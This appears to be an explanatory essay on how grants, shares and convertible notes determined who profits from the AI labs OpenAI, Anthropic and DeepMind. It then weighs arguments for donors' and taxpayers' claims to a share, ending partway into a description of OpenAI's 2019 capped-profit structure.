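# Who should capture the returns from transformative AI built with charitable, public and corporate money

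## Who paid for advanced AI, and what each funder received

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google's DeepMind laboratory (which makes Gemini) are among the companies closest to building it, and none of them reached this point on its own earnings. Governments financed much of the university research on neural networks, the technique behind all three products. Donors financed OpenAI's first years. Private investors, several of them worried about the dangers of the technology, put money into DeepMind and Anthropic when both were small. Google then bought DeepMind, and large technology companies supplied OpenAI and Anthropic with far more money than earlier funders had.

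Much of the early money was mission-driven funding, meaning money given or invested mainly to serve a public purpose rather than for profit. Some of the people who provided it have no financial stake today, while others hold, or have sold, stakes worth billions of dollars. The legal form of the money is a much better guide to who got paid than the amount or the date, though both varied enormously. The dispute over who should share in the profits and who should have a say in the companies concerns both fairness and law, and it has already reached the courts.

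### Grants, shares and the claim to what is left

A grant is money given for a purpose. The recipient does not repay it, and the giver gains no ownership. The giver can attach conditions, such as regular reports or a board seat, but once the recipient has spent the money as agreed, neither side owes the other anything.

A share is a unit of ownership that gives its holder a residual claim, the right to whatever value is left after the company has paid every fixed or limited claim. Suppose a company takes in $100 million in a year and owes $75 million in wages, rent and interest. The remaining $25 million belongs to the shareholders. If a breakthrough raises income tenfold to $1 billion and the bills stay the same, the shareholders' part grows 37-fold to $925 million, while the lender and the landlord still collect the agreed sum. Anthropic has creditors of this kind. Rijo (2026) reported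 in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom, a chip company, holds $42 billion of notes that finance Anthropic's chip rent. The notes earn 9% interest however valuable Anthropic becomes.

Shares normally carry cash-flow rights, which entitle the holder to a part of the money, and control rights, which let the holder appoint directors and make decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated the two. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity at the top of OpenAI, came out of the company's October 2025 restructuring with 26% of the shares in the operating company, but it appoints all of that company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*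 when the company listed on the stock exchange in November 2026. Anthropic's seven founders keep control through a single special share. Rijo found two charities that own Anthropic shares but whose votes are cast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may charge fees, run a surplus and pay salaries, but it must spend any surplus on its stated purpose and may not distribute it to founders, directors or donors. Nobody therefore holds a personal residual claim, meaning a right to what is left after the organization meets its obligations, and a donor has no more right to its assets than a stranger has. A nonprofit may still own shares in an ordinary company, and OpenAI has relied on that since 2019. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Its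 shareholders keep the whole residual claim. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations.

### Donors to OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and announced $1 billion in commitments from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers, but it received far less. OpenAI (2024) reported less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. It also said that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and that Musk had pressed for the larger headline number. TechStory, working from the charity's tax filings, put all donations through 2021 at $133.2 million. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. These figures agree, since subtracting $38 million from $133.2 million leaves about $95 million for the other donors. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put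 on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* recounts that Musk said in 2023 he had donated $100 million, which is inconsistent with the other figures.

Musk gave OpenAI money in quarterly instalments and also paid the rent on an office building. AP calls the $38 million he gave an investment, but he received no shares because a nonprofit has none to issue. Testifying in 2026, he called it "essentially free funding" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*).

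Musk had tried to change the terms. By OpenAI's account, its founders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, and late that year they agreed with Musk to create a for-profit company. Musk then asked for majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. This would have made a donor an owner with both cash-flow and control rights, and the others refused. OpenAI published this account while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, which is a reason for some caution, though it quoted Musk's emails to support parts of it. Musk left in February 2018. A federal court dismissed the lawsuit in May 2026 because Musk had filed it too late.

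Without Musk's money, OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, half of its goal. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* lists the main donors, including the foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman; Amazon's cloud business; Alameda Research, the trading firm of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried; and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

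Good Ventures' grant to OpenAI was a more deliberate exchange. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which advised the foundation on its giving, recommended a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year. It was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything within its mission. In exchange, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from this partnership, not from the money alone. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

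Open Philanthropy acquired a small control right, a board seat that lasted a few years, but no cash-flow right. It thought it fairly likely that, if transformative AI came within about 20 years, OpenAI would be "an extraordinarily important organization". An investor who believed that would have wanted shares, but neither of the two organisations that Open Philanthropy thought best fitted its aims had any to sell. OpenAI was a nonprofit, and Google already owned DeepMind.

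The donations ended up supporting something of great value, but the charity owns it and the donors have no share. In the October 2025 recapitalization, OpenAI exchanged investors' capped interests for ordinary shares, and the Foundation received its 26% along with a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later if the price rises far enough. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times on the charity's tax filing, reports that the Foundation entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Those holdings are worth roughly 1,250 times everything the donors gave, although later investors and the staff plainly did much to create the value. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion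 commitment to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. Donors who cared only about the mission might regard that as a good return.

### Taxpayers

Governments paid first. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections among many simple units. In 1958 the US Navy presented an early one, the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the Office of Naval Research. The same office and a private foundation supported the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that made backpropagation widely known. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, so that the program can correct all of them at once, and developers still use it to train the leading models. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced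 Research, a charity that gets much of its income from Canadian governments, started a programme on neural computation under Hinton, when few other funders were interested in the subject.

These were grants and research contracts, and the results went into journals that anyone could read. Neither the Navy nor the Canadian institute acquired a stake in the companies that later used the work. The know-how left the universities mostly with the researchers themselves. Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, formed a small company that Google bought in 2013, and two years later Sutskever helped to found OpenAI. The founders of such a company could sell their shares, but the taxpayers who had helped to train them held none, and collect from the AI companies only the taxes that any company pays.

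Public money was only one of several sources of funding for advanced AI. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, employed Yann LeCun while he did important work on neural networks that read images, and Google's researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The public's exact share of the credit is probably impossible to calculate, but the public holds no equity in return for its funding.

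### Investors with a mission

Some funders with motives close to Open Philanthropy's bought shares instead. DeepMind, which three founders started in London in 2010, took early money from Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, from Musk and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent much of his fortune on reducing the risks of AI. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about £400 million, according to press reports. The shareholders received their portions of the price, and whatever DeepMind has earned or invented since belongs to Google.

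Tallinn invested again when former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, set up Anthropic. In May 2021 Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Both men had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's stock-market filing that it had raised $141 billion by October 2026, so the first round was less than a tenth of one percent of the total. Investors in that round received shares, and with them a part of whatever the company would have left over.

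A few months later Bankman-Fried, another adherent of the movement, invested $500 million through Alameda. Huxiu puts the stake at about 13.56% of a company that then had some 40 employees and no public product. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange Bankman-Fried also ran, collapsed in 2022, and he was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. The Anthropic shares passed to the bankruptcy estate, which had to raise cash for the people FTX owed. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) puts the stake at 7.84% by 2024. It had shrunk largely through dilution, because each issue of new shares makes the existing ones a smaller fraction of the company. The estate sold the stake that year for about $1.3 billion, some $800 million more than Bankman-Fried had paid.

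The estate could have paid out far more if it had waited. Huxiu valued the same shares at over $30 billion just before the stock-market listing. The gain went to the 2024 buyers, including Jane Street, a trading firm that had once employed Bankman-Fried. *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts the buyers' combined gain at about $35 billion. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that one buyer, the Dubai developer Hussain Sajwani, paid $50 million and now values his holding at $3 billion. His valuation is more than twice what the average gain on the sale would imply.

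An investor's reasons for buying shares do not bind later owners. Bankman-Fried may have bought into Anthropic out of concern about AI, but the law treated the stake as ordinary property, and the bankruptcy estate sold it to the highest bidders to repay creditors. The creditors still did well from the investment. If Alameda had given Anthropic the $500 million as a gift, the estate would have had no shares to sell and could only have sued to recover the money.

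### Corporate investors

Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft supplied the costly cloud computing power OpenAI needed in exchange for extensive rights over OpenAI's work. Investors' returns were initially capped, but the recapitalization removed the cap and left Microsoft with roughly 27% of the company. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, so Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times its investment.

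Some of Anthropic's corporate funding came as convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. The lender has a fixed claim if the company does badly and a residual claim if it does well. Amazon's notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The shares went on sale to the public at $83. The stock that Amazon receives has no vote, but it becomes ordinary voting stock when Amazon sells it, so the buyer gets the control right.

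According to Lichtenberg's figures from the final prospectus, Amazon holds 14.6%, worth about $161 billion, and Google holds 13.4%, worth about $147 billion. The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion in total, so their combined paper gain is around $260 billion. Amazon also still holds some unconverted notes, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%.

Amazon and Google also earn money from Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces, on which those companies keep a fee, made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has to meet these fixed or limited claims before anything is left for shareholders, who include Amazon and Google.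 Donors and taxpayers have no claim as suppliers or as shareholders.

### How much the form mattered

Microsoft invested about a hundred times what all of OpenAI's donors gave together, but that difference doesn't explain why the donors received no return. If their $133.2 million had bought shares on Microsoft's terms, those shares would have been worth about $1.4 billion in October 2025. Most of the donors also gave before Microsoft invested, when the risk of failure was higher, and early investors usually get a better price for taking that risk.

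The clearest evidence that returns depended on the form of funding comes from funders who both donated and invested. Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI and has no stake from the gift, while Moskovitz's own purchase four years later was of shares in Anthropic, which the stock market valued at $1.5 trillion on listing. Alameda donated to OpenAI and bought into Anthropic, and FTX's creditors got $1.3 billion from the purchase. Amazon's cloud business also appears among OpenAI's donors, but Amazon's wealth in this field comes from Anthropic's notes. Luck in choosing Anthropic over OpenAI does not explain differences this large, because AP reported a value of $852 billion for OpenAI in May 2026.

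Some people received equity in OpenAI for their work, without having to invest cash. Brockman testified that he held a stake worth about $30 billion, and current and former employees own part of the 47% that belongs to neither Microsoft nor the Foundation.

Only funders that held shares made money, as the table shows, and how much they made depended on the dates and prices at which they bought and sold. Amazon's earliest notes convert at a fortieth of the price Google paid for its last $10 billion of Anthropic stock, and the FTX estate gave up most of its gain by selling two years before the listing.

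| Funder | What it gave | Terms | What it holds now |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canadian governments | Research money for neural networks, from the 1950s on | Grants and contracts, with open publication | No stake in the companies |
| Elon Musk | About $38 million to OpenAI | Gift | No stake from the gift |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $30 million to OpenAI, from 2017 | Gift, with a board seat | No stake; the seat has lapsed |
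| OpenAI's other donors | Roughly $65 million | Gifts | No stake from the gifts |
| OpenAI Foundation | The laboratory that the donors had paid for | Owner of the for-profit company since 2019 | 26% at the recapitalization, a warrant, and the power to appoint the directors |
| DeepMind's early investors | Start-up capital, from 2010 | Shares | Nothing; Google bought them out in 2014 |
| Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | Part of Anthropic's $124 million first round, 2021 | Shares | Whatever shares they have kept, now tradable on the stock exchange |
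| Alameda and FTX | $500 million to Anthropic, 2021 | Shares | Nothing; the estate sold them for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors |
| Microsoft | More than $13 billion to OpenAI, from 2019 | Capped returns and rights over OpenAI's work, then ordinary shares | Roughly 27% at the recapitalization |
| Google | The purchase price of DeepMind; about $33 billion to Anthropic | Full ownership of DeepMind; non-voting shares in Anthropic | All of DeepMind; 13.4% of Anthropic, about $147 billion |
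| Amazon | About $18 billion to Anthropic | Notes convertible into non-voting shares | 14.6% of Anthropic, about $161 billion, and unconverted notes |

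## What could entitle a funder to a share

The legal form of the money explains why Microsoft holds shares in OpenAI and the donors do not, but it does not settle whether the donors deserved more or whether Microsoft deserved ten times its investment. People who think that donors or taxpayers got too little rely on five arguments, which support claims of very different sizes. Most of the careful writing on these arguments concerns medicines, because Americans have argued since 1980 over who should profit from drugs that public research helped to create.

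Two invented cases help distinguish the arguments. In the seed grant case, a foundation gives $1 million to a laboratory that would otherwise have closed, and the laboratory grows into a company worth $1 trillion. In the open research case, a government pays for university research, which the scientists publish for anyone to use free of charge. Many companies use it, and a few become very rich.

### "Our money made it possible"

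The claim from contribution runs:

1. The company would not exist without the grant.
2. People who contribute to a joint success deserve a part of its value in proportion to what they contributed.
3. The foundation therefore deserves a part of the company's value.

The second premise is old and widely accepted. Wolitz's *What We Are Owed* (2026) traces it to Aristotle, who thought that people dividing a common fund should receive shares in proportion to what they put in, and proposes it as the default for publicly funded drugs. American limited partnerships divide distributions this way unless the partners agree otherwise. The drug company Astellas accepted the principle in a comment to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, writing that if federal money had paid for 1% of a drug's development, Medicare should lower the price by no more than 1%.

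A share proportional to a funder's contribution is hard to calculate when several contributions were necessary. Suppose a trillion-dollar company needed a foundation's $1 million, its founders' idea and $10 billion from later investors, and would have come to nothing if any one of them had been missing. The foundation can truthfully say that the whole trillion depended on its grant. The founders and the investors can say the same of their contributions, so the three shares add up to 300%. This happens because each claim measures what would be lost without one contribution, and removing any of the three would lose the same trillion. The total has no upper limit, since other contributors, such as a landlord who let the laboratory pay its rent late, may also have been necessary.

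Other measures give smaller answers, and they disagree wildly.

| Way of measuring | The foundation's part of $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| Value lost if the grant had never come | $1 trillion |
| Equal parts for the three necessary contributors | $333 billion |
| Part of all the money put in | About $100 million |
| Value lost if another donor stood ready with the same sum | Nothing |

The equal split comes from a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they might have joined. Here the value appears only when the last of the three arrives, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third. Judges sometimes do something similar with patents that every phone maker must use to meet a technical standard. Wolitz describes courts that calculate a total royalty for the standard and then, for lack of a better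 method, give each patent the same share.

Credit is harder to divide in real cases, because nobody can say when the work began. Silver and Hyman (2020), in *Pharmaceutical Pricing When Success Has Many Parents*, tried to divide it for Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug that went on sale at $84,000 a course. Pharmasset, the small company that developed the drug, received about $2.5 million in grants between 2000 and 2006 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. It later spent $62.4 million on the molecule. By those two figures, the public paid about 4% of the cost. But the NIH also spent $752 million on hepatitis C research from 2008 to 2014, and counting all of that raises the public share to more than 90%. Some of that money surely came too late to help, or went to work that Pharmasset never used. Silver and Hyman call the choice of what to include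 arbitrary, and that seems right.

*Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016* (Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on the scale of the public contribution to new drugs. The researchers searched for published research on all 210 new drugs that US regulators approved in those years and on their biological targets, the molecules in the body on which the drugs act. They found more than two million papers and linked 29% of them to NIH grants, with related funding of more than $100 billion, about a fifth of the agency's budget over the period. Every drug had some NIH-funded research behind it.

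In 2023 Cleary, Jackson and colleagues extended the work to 2019 in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*. They found NIH funding behind 354 of 356 drugs, totaling $187 billion. They estimated that the agency spent at least as much per approved drug as industry did, counting the costs of failed projects and of waiting for results on both sides. But the kind of research matters as much as the amount. The NIH spent an average of about $1.3 billion on research into each target and only about $52 million on each drug. *Government as the first investor in biopharmaceutical innovation*, a working paper on the same drugs, counts 219 targets for the 356 products, so a single body of research often served several companies. The method also measures how much relevant research existed, not how much a company needed. And federally funded patents wholly cover only a few drugs.

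Most of this money therefore resembles the open research case, where the contribution can be enormous but the claim against any one company is still weak. Every rival could read the same papers, so the papers cannot explain why one company is worth $1 trillion and another went bankrupt. Silver and Hyman compare public research to the Austin Convention Center, which the city built with public money. Nearby hotels and restaurants do better because of it. The city taxes hotel stays to help pay for the building, but it puts no special tax on restaurant meals and doesn't cap anyone's prices. A tax on a whole industry that benefits from public research would follow the same logic, but charging only the industry's most successful company would not.

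### "We paid when failure was likely"

The best-known advocate of the claim from risk is the economist Mariana Mazzucato, whose book *The Entrepreneurial State* appeared in 2013. Her argument, in outline:

1. Taxpayers and other early funders commit money when success is unlikely, with no guarantee of any return.
2. Those who bear the risk of failure should share in the gains from success.
3. Taxpayers and other early funders should therefore share in the gains.

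Lazonick and Mazzucato (2013), in *The risk-reward nexus in the innovation-inequality relationship*, dispute the usual defence of the residual claim, that shareholders deserve what is left over because only they can end up with nothing. They argue that taxpayers have no guaranteed return either, and nor do workers who put in more effort than their current pay requires. Meanwhile, someone who buys existing shares on the stock market gives the company no new money and can sell at any moment. Lazonick and Mazzucato also reject the view that government only repairs gaps that markets leave. In their account, officials at the US National Science Foundation backed nanotechnology when business was unwilling to.

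Lazonick and Mazzucato want companies that benefited from public investment to return a percentage of their gains, in addition to paying ordinary taxes. Governments might keep a "golden share" of the returns on patents that resulted from their spending, or Google might repay some money to the National Science Foundation, which funded its original algorithm. They point to Brazil's state development bank, which earned a 21% return on equity from its investments in biotechnology and renewable energy.

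Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford whom Wolitz quotes, objects that this can undo the purpose of the public money. Suppose a drug would cost $100 million to develop and earn its maker only $87 million, so no company will develop it. If the government pays $13 million, the maker can break even and patients get the drug. But if the government then takes 13% of the earnings because it paid 13% of the cost, the maker loses about $11 million, and a maker that expected this would not develop the drug.

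Wolitz accepts Ouellette's objection for diseases that offer companies almost no market, such as those that mainly affect the very poor. But governments also pay to speed up products that companies had good reason to develop anyway, including vaccines against common and dangerous infections, and a modest public share would not necessarily stop those projects. Wolitz adds that Ouellette's point concerns whether the government offered the right amount to get a drug made, which is a separate question from how to divide the gains once the drug succeeds. That seems right, although a company deciding whether to begin will count both the government's payment and its own share of later gains. Ouellette's objection defeats the case for taking a fixed percentage from every funded product, but it leaves room for the public to share in profits well beyond what the company needed.

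A donor's claim to a share has a further difficulty. The foundation in the seed grant case gave its $1 million away for good, so it was $1 million poorer whether the laboratory failed or flourished. Its risk was that the money would achieve nothing. If it wanted the research to succeed, that success was its reward. This argument is harder to apply to taxpayers, because they did not choose to contribute.

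The argument from risk at least suggests how large the share should be. If one such laboratory in a thousand succeeds, a foundation that gives $1 million to each of a thousand must, to recover its money before interest, collect $1 billion from the winner, not just the $1 million it gave that laboratory. That is only a tenth of one percent of the company, far below the equal third that the contribution argument might support. In the open research case, the public also took the risk that the scientists would find nothing worth knowing, and it received the same findings as everybody else.

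### "We gave on stated terms"

A funder who can point to a promise needs no theory of credit or risk:

1. The funder gave money on stated terms, and the recipient accepted it.
2. Anyone who accepts money on terms must keep to them.
3. The terms limited private profit, or reserved a share for the funder or the public.
4. The funder can therefore insist on that limit or that share.

The parties' agreement sets the size of a funder's claim. If a grant agreement gave a foundation 1% of a laboratory now worth $1 trillion, the foundation's stake is worth $10 billion, even if the laboratory could easily have found the money elsewhere.

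Most gifts don't satisfy premise 3. Open Philanthropy asked OpenAI for a board seat and influence over safety work, and got both. Other donors relied on public statements that OpenAI would benefit humanity, but a statement of purpose doesn't specify who receives what. People can reasonably disagree about whether a large commercial company serves such a purpose better than a small charity.

A defender of the donors can answer that the donors were still promised their money would serve a particular purpose. That promise gives them no right to money, but it does give them a reason to object if gifts made for a public purpose end up enriching private owners. Any remedy would go to the charity or its beneficiaries, and how far a donor can enforce the promise depends on charity law and the gift documents. This claim suits OpenAI's donors better than a claim to shares, which they never bought. In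 the open research case, the claim has already been met, because the public paid for published findings and the scientists published them.

### "We are paying twice"

In 1980 the US Congress debated what became the Bayh-Dole Act, the law that lets universities and companies own the inventions they make with federal research money. Senator Russell Long objected that taxpayers would "subsidize a private monopoly and have to pay twice". Politicians of both parties have repeated the complaint ever since. Spelled out, it goes:

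1. Taxpayers paid part of the cost of the research.
2. The company charges buyers for that same cost in the price of the product.
3. Nobody should pay for the same thing twice.
4. The company should therefore take the public's part out of the price, or pay it back.

In Wolitz's example, a company and the government each put $500 into a drug. The company then sets a price meant to recover the full $1,000, so buyers pay again for the half the government had already covered.

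Economists usually dispute premise 2. Companies charge what buyers will pay, and a 2022 study of drugs approved between 2009 and 2018 found no association between research spending and price. If prices do not reflect costs, they do not include a second charge for research that could be removed. Wolitz answers that drug companies defend high prices by citing the cost of research, and that governments defend patents the same way. A company that uses this argument against price cuts can hardly reject it when asked who paid for the research.

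Premise 3 is weaker than it sounds, because if the drug would never have appeared without both the $500 grant and the prospect of the full price, buyers got something for each payment. Wolitz rejects the pay-twice principle for this reason and because, even where it succeeds, it produces only a refund. The foundation in the seed grant case would get $1 million back from a company worth $1 trillion. In the open research case, perhaps nobody pays twice, because competitors can use the same findings. A company therefore cannot charge extra for them, though it can charge for whatever it added and patented.

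A common reply is that taxpayers have already been repaid through the better products, jobs and tax revenue that innovation brings. By one official account, Congress considered these sufficient repayment when it passed the Bayh-Dole Act. The best-known supporting estimate is from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who calculated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value their innovations create for society.

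Nordhaus treated an innovation as something that lowers the cost of making a product. At first the innovator cuts the price by less than the cost has fallen and keeps the difference as extra profit. That profit shrinks as rivals copy or overtake the innovation, while society goes on benefiting from the lower cost. The innovator's share of the total gain depends on how much of the saving it keeps at the start and how fast that portion erodes. Using data on productivity and profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at the start and that this share eroded by about 20% a year.

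A simplified formula gives the innovator's share of the total gains as *a* × *d* / (*d* + *e*), where *a* is the starting share, *e* is the yearly rate at which it erodes, and *d* is the rate at which people discount future gains, after allowing for growth. With *a* at 7%, *e* at 20% and *d* at 9%, the result is 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or about 2.2%. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again concluded that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction of the gains.

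If the trillion-dollar company captured an average share of the value it created, its innovations would be worth about $45 trillion to society, which is a good answer to the claim that the public got nothing. The public would be repaid mostly through cheaper and better products, since a 21% tax on the innovator's profits would collect less than half a percent of the total value.

The fact that society keeps about 98% of the value of innovation is a weak reason to refuse a funder a share of the company. Society would keep about as much even if private investors had paid for everything, so the 98% cannot be repayment for the grant in particular. It also goes to buyers abroad, not only to the taxpayers who funded the research. The innovator's 2.2% is an average that depends on fast copying. A drugmaker with a strong patent keeps more, and so might an AI company whose rivals could not afford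 to catch up.

Mazzucato's answer, in New Statesman's *New Times*, was that the state does in theory collect its reward through tax, but not if the companies that gain most pay very little of it. Lazonick and Mazzucato note that the top US tax rate on capital gains, the profit from selling assets such as shares, fell from nearly 40% in 1976 to under 16% in 2006. That complaint supports higher taxes on all profitable companies at least as well as it supports a special claim on those that used public research.

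### "It belongs to everyone"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* (2014) what he called the common good principle: people should develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity. Lucas Perry, who hosts Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, described it as the idea that the windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, tries to serve. Bostrom later gave an argument for universal benefit in a paper with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. According to a reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, it comes down to this:

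1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk of catastrophe, whether or not they agreed to it.
2. Anyone forced to take a risk deserves a share of the reward.
3. Everyone therefore deserves a share.

Premise 2 conflicts with how people ordinarily treat danger. Drivers and airlines put strangers at risk every day, and the law requires them to take care, carry insurance and pay for the harm they do, but not to share their profits with everyone they endanger. The reply is that damages only work when somebody survives to claim them and the company can afford to pay, and neither would be true after a catastrophe on this scale. A share of the gains, promised beforehand, may be the only compensation most people could collect. But they would receive it only if things turned out well, and it would not give anyone the right to run the risk without asking them.

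The same paper also argues, more practically, that a very small share could satisfy a great many people if the gains are large enough. Its notes give the example of 0.00001% of economic output paying everyone $40,000 a year. For eight billion people that would cost $320 trillion a year, nearly three times what the world now produces, so the example assumes an economy about 30 million times the size of today's.

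This argument gives a funder no advantage. The foundation's staff, Microsoft's shareholders and a farmer who has never used a computer all have the same claim, whether or not the research was published. This conflicts with the arguments from contribution and risk, which divide the gains unequally by design. The two kinds of claim can coexist if investors first receive what they were promised and everyone shares what remains.

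### Terms agreed in advance and claims made after success

A foundation can write a royalty into its grant before the laboratory has achieved anything, or argue that it deserves one after the company is worth $1 trillion. Even if its arguments are the same in both cases, the two approaches affect the next funder very differently.

Suppose an investor is considering putting $1 billion into the laboratory for a stake with a one in ten chance of being worth $15 billion. The stake is worth $1.5 billion on average, so the investor goes ahead. Now suppose that earlier funders of successful companies have a record of suing for a third of the company and winning. The stake is then worth $10 billion if all goes well and $1 billion on average, which is exactly what it costs, so a cautious investor will put the money elsewhere. Without that investment the company is never formed, and the foundation's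 right to a third of it is worth nothing.

A written claim to a third would reduce the stake by the same amount, but the investor would know about it before paying. They could ask for a stake half as large again, which would restore the original $15 billion, or the foundation could settle for a tenth to bring them in. Neither adjustment is possible for a claim that does not yet exist. A later claim has no natural ceiling, because three necessary contributors can each demand everything. It is also made after the investor has spent the money and can no longer walk away, which gives the claimant a lot of bargaining power. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

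A surprise levy on a company that has already succeeded can discourage people from funding the next one, even though it cannot discourage an investment made ten years earlier. Surprises that favour investors can likewise discourage donors. OpenAI's recapitalization removed the cap on investors' returns, so donors have good reason to put less trust in similar promises to cap returns.

The dispute over Truvada, an HIV drug, shows that later claims can be awkward even when the case for them is strong. US government scientists did much of the work showing that the drug could prevent infection, and the government patented that use. The manufacturer, Gilead, earned billions from the drug. Silver and Hyman criticize the complaint that taxpayers pay twice, but even they describe Gilead's returns on preventive use as massively disproportionate to the costs and risks it bore. They still opposed the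 government's 2019 patent infringement lawsuit, because Gilead had quickly turned public research into a product, as the sponsors of the Bayh-Dole Act wanted, and any damages would have borne little relation to what taxpayers had spent. A jury found for Gilead in 2023.

Silver and Hyman would rather replace drug patents with prizes, which reward inventors without giving them a monopoly. If patents stay, they want the government to demand a royalty when it licenses an invention, based on the invention's value and the risk of failure. Mazzucato's position has moved close to supporting such a royalty, or perhaps was always close. In *The inclusive entrepreneurial state* (IFS, 2022), she called for building the sharing of risks and rewards into innovation itself, so that governments have less to redistribute afterwards. The special levies that she and Lazonick proposed could also count as terms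 set in advance if a government published the formula before anyone knew which companies would owe the money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), the psychologist Joshua Greene argues that people should declare that advanced AI "is not a private good" before they know who will have it.

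A funder that sets terms in advance risks having the other side refuse them. From 1989 to 1995 the NIH required a reasonable price for products from its joint research agreements with companies. The agency later reported that many companies had stopped working with it as a result. But a company that refuses terms in advance has lost nothing, and the funder can offer easier terms to the next one.

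## Capped profits and the return above the cap

Terms set in advance must give the other side a reason to accept them. In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit needed billions of dollars from investors but wanted any enormous profit to go to the public. It created a capped-profit company, which limited investors' total return to a set multiple of their investment and passed any excess to the nonprofit. The arrangement lasted six and a half years.

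### How the 2019 design worked

OpenAI (2019) announced the new company, OpenAI LP, in March of that year. LP stands for limited partnership, a business whose investors share in the profits but do not run it. The nonprofit's board was in charge, and money was to flow in this order:

1. Each investor agreed a limit on its total return before paying in. Employees received stakes in the company with limits of their own.
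2. If the company prospered, it would pay investors and employees until they reached those limits.
3. Everything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit was therefore entitled to whatever was left after investors reached their caps, but those caps were very high. First-round investors, including the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation, could receive up to 100 times their money. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million could collect $1 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. Some people already doubted that OpenAI would end up any different from other AI startups. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, who would be taking less risk.

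OpenAI played down the size of these claims, saying that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts, and everyone who held a stake signed a document accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their entire stake. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that it might change the structure "as the world changes".

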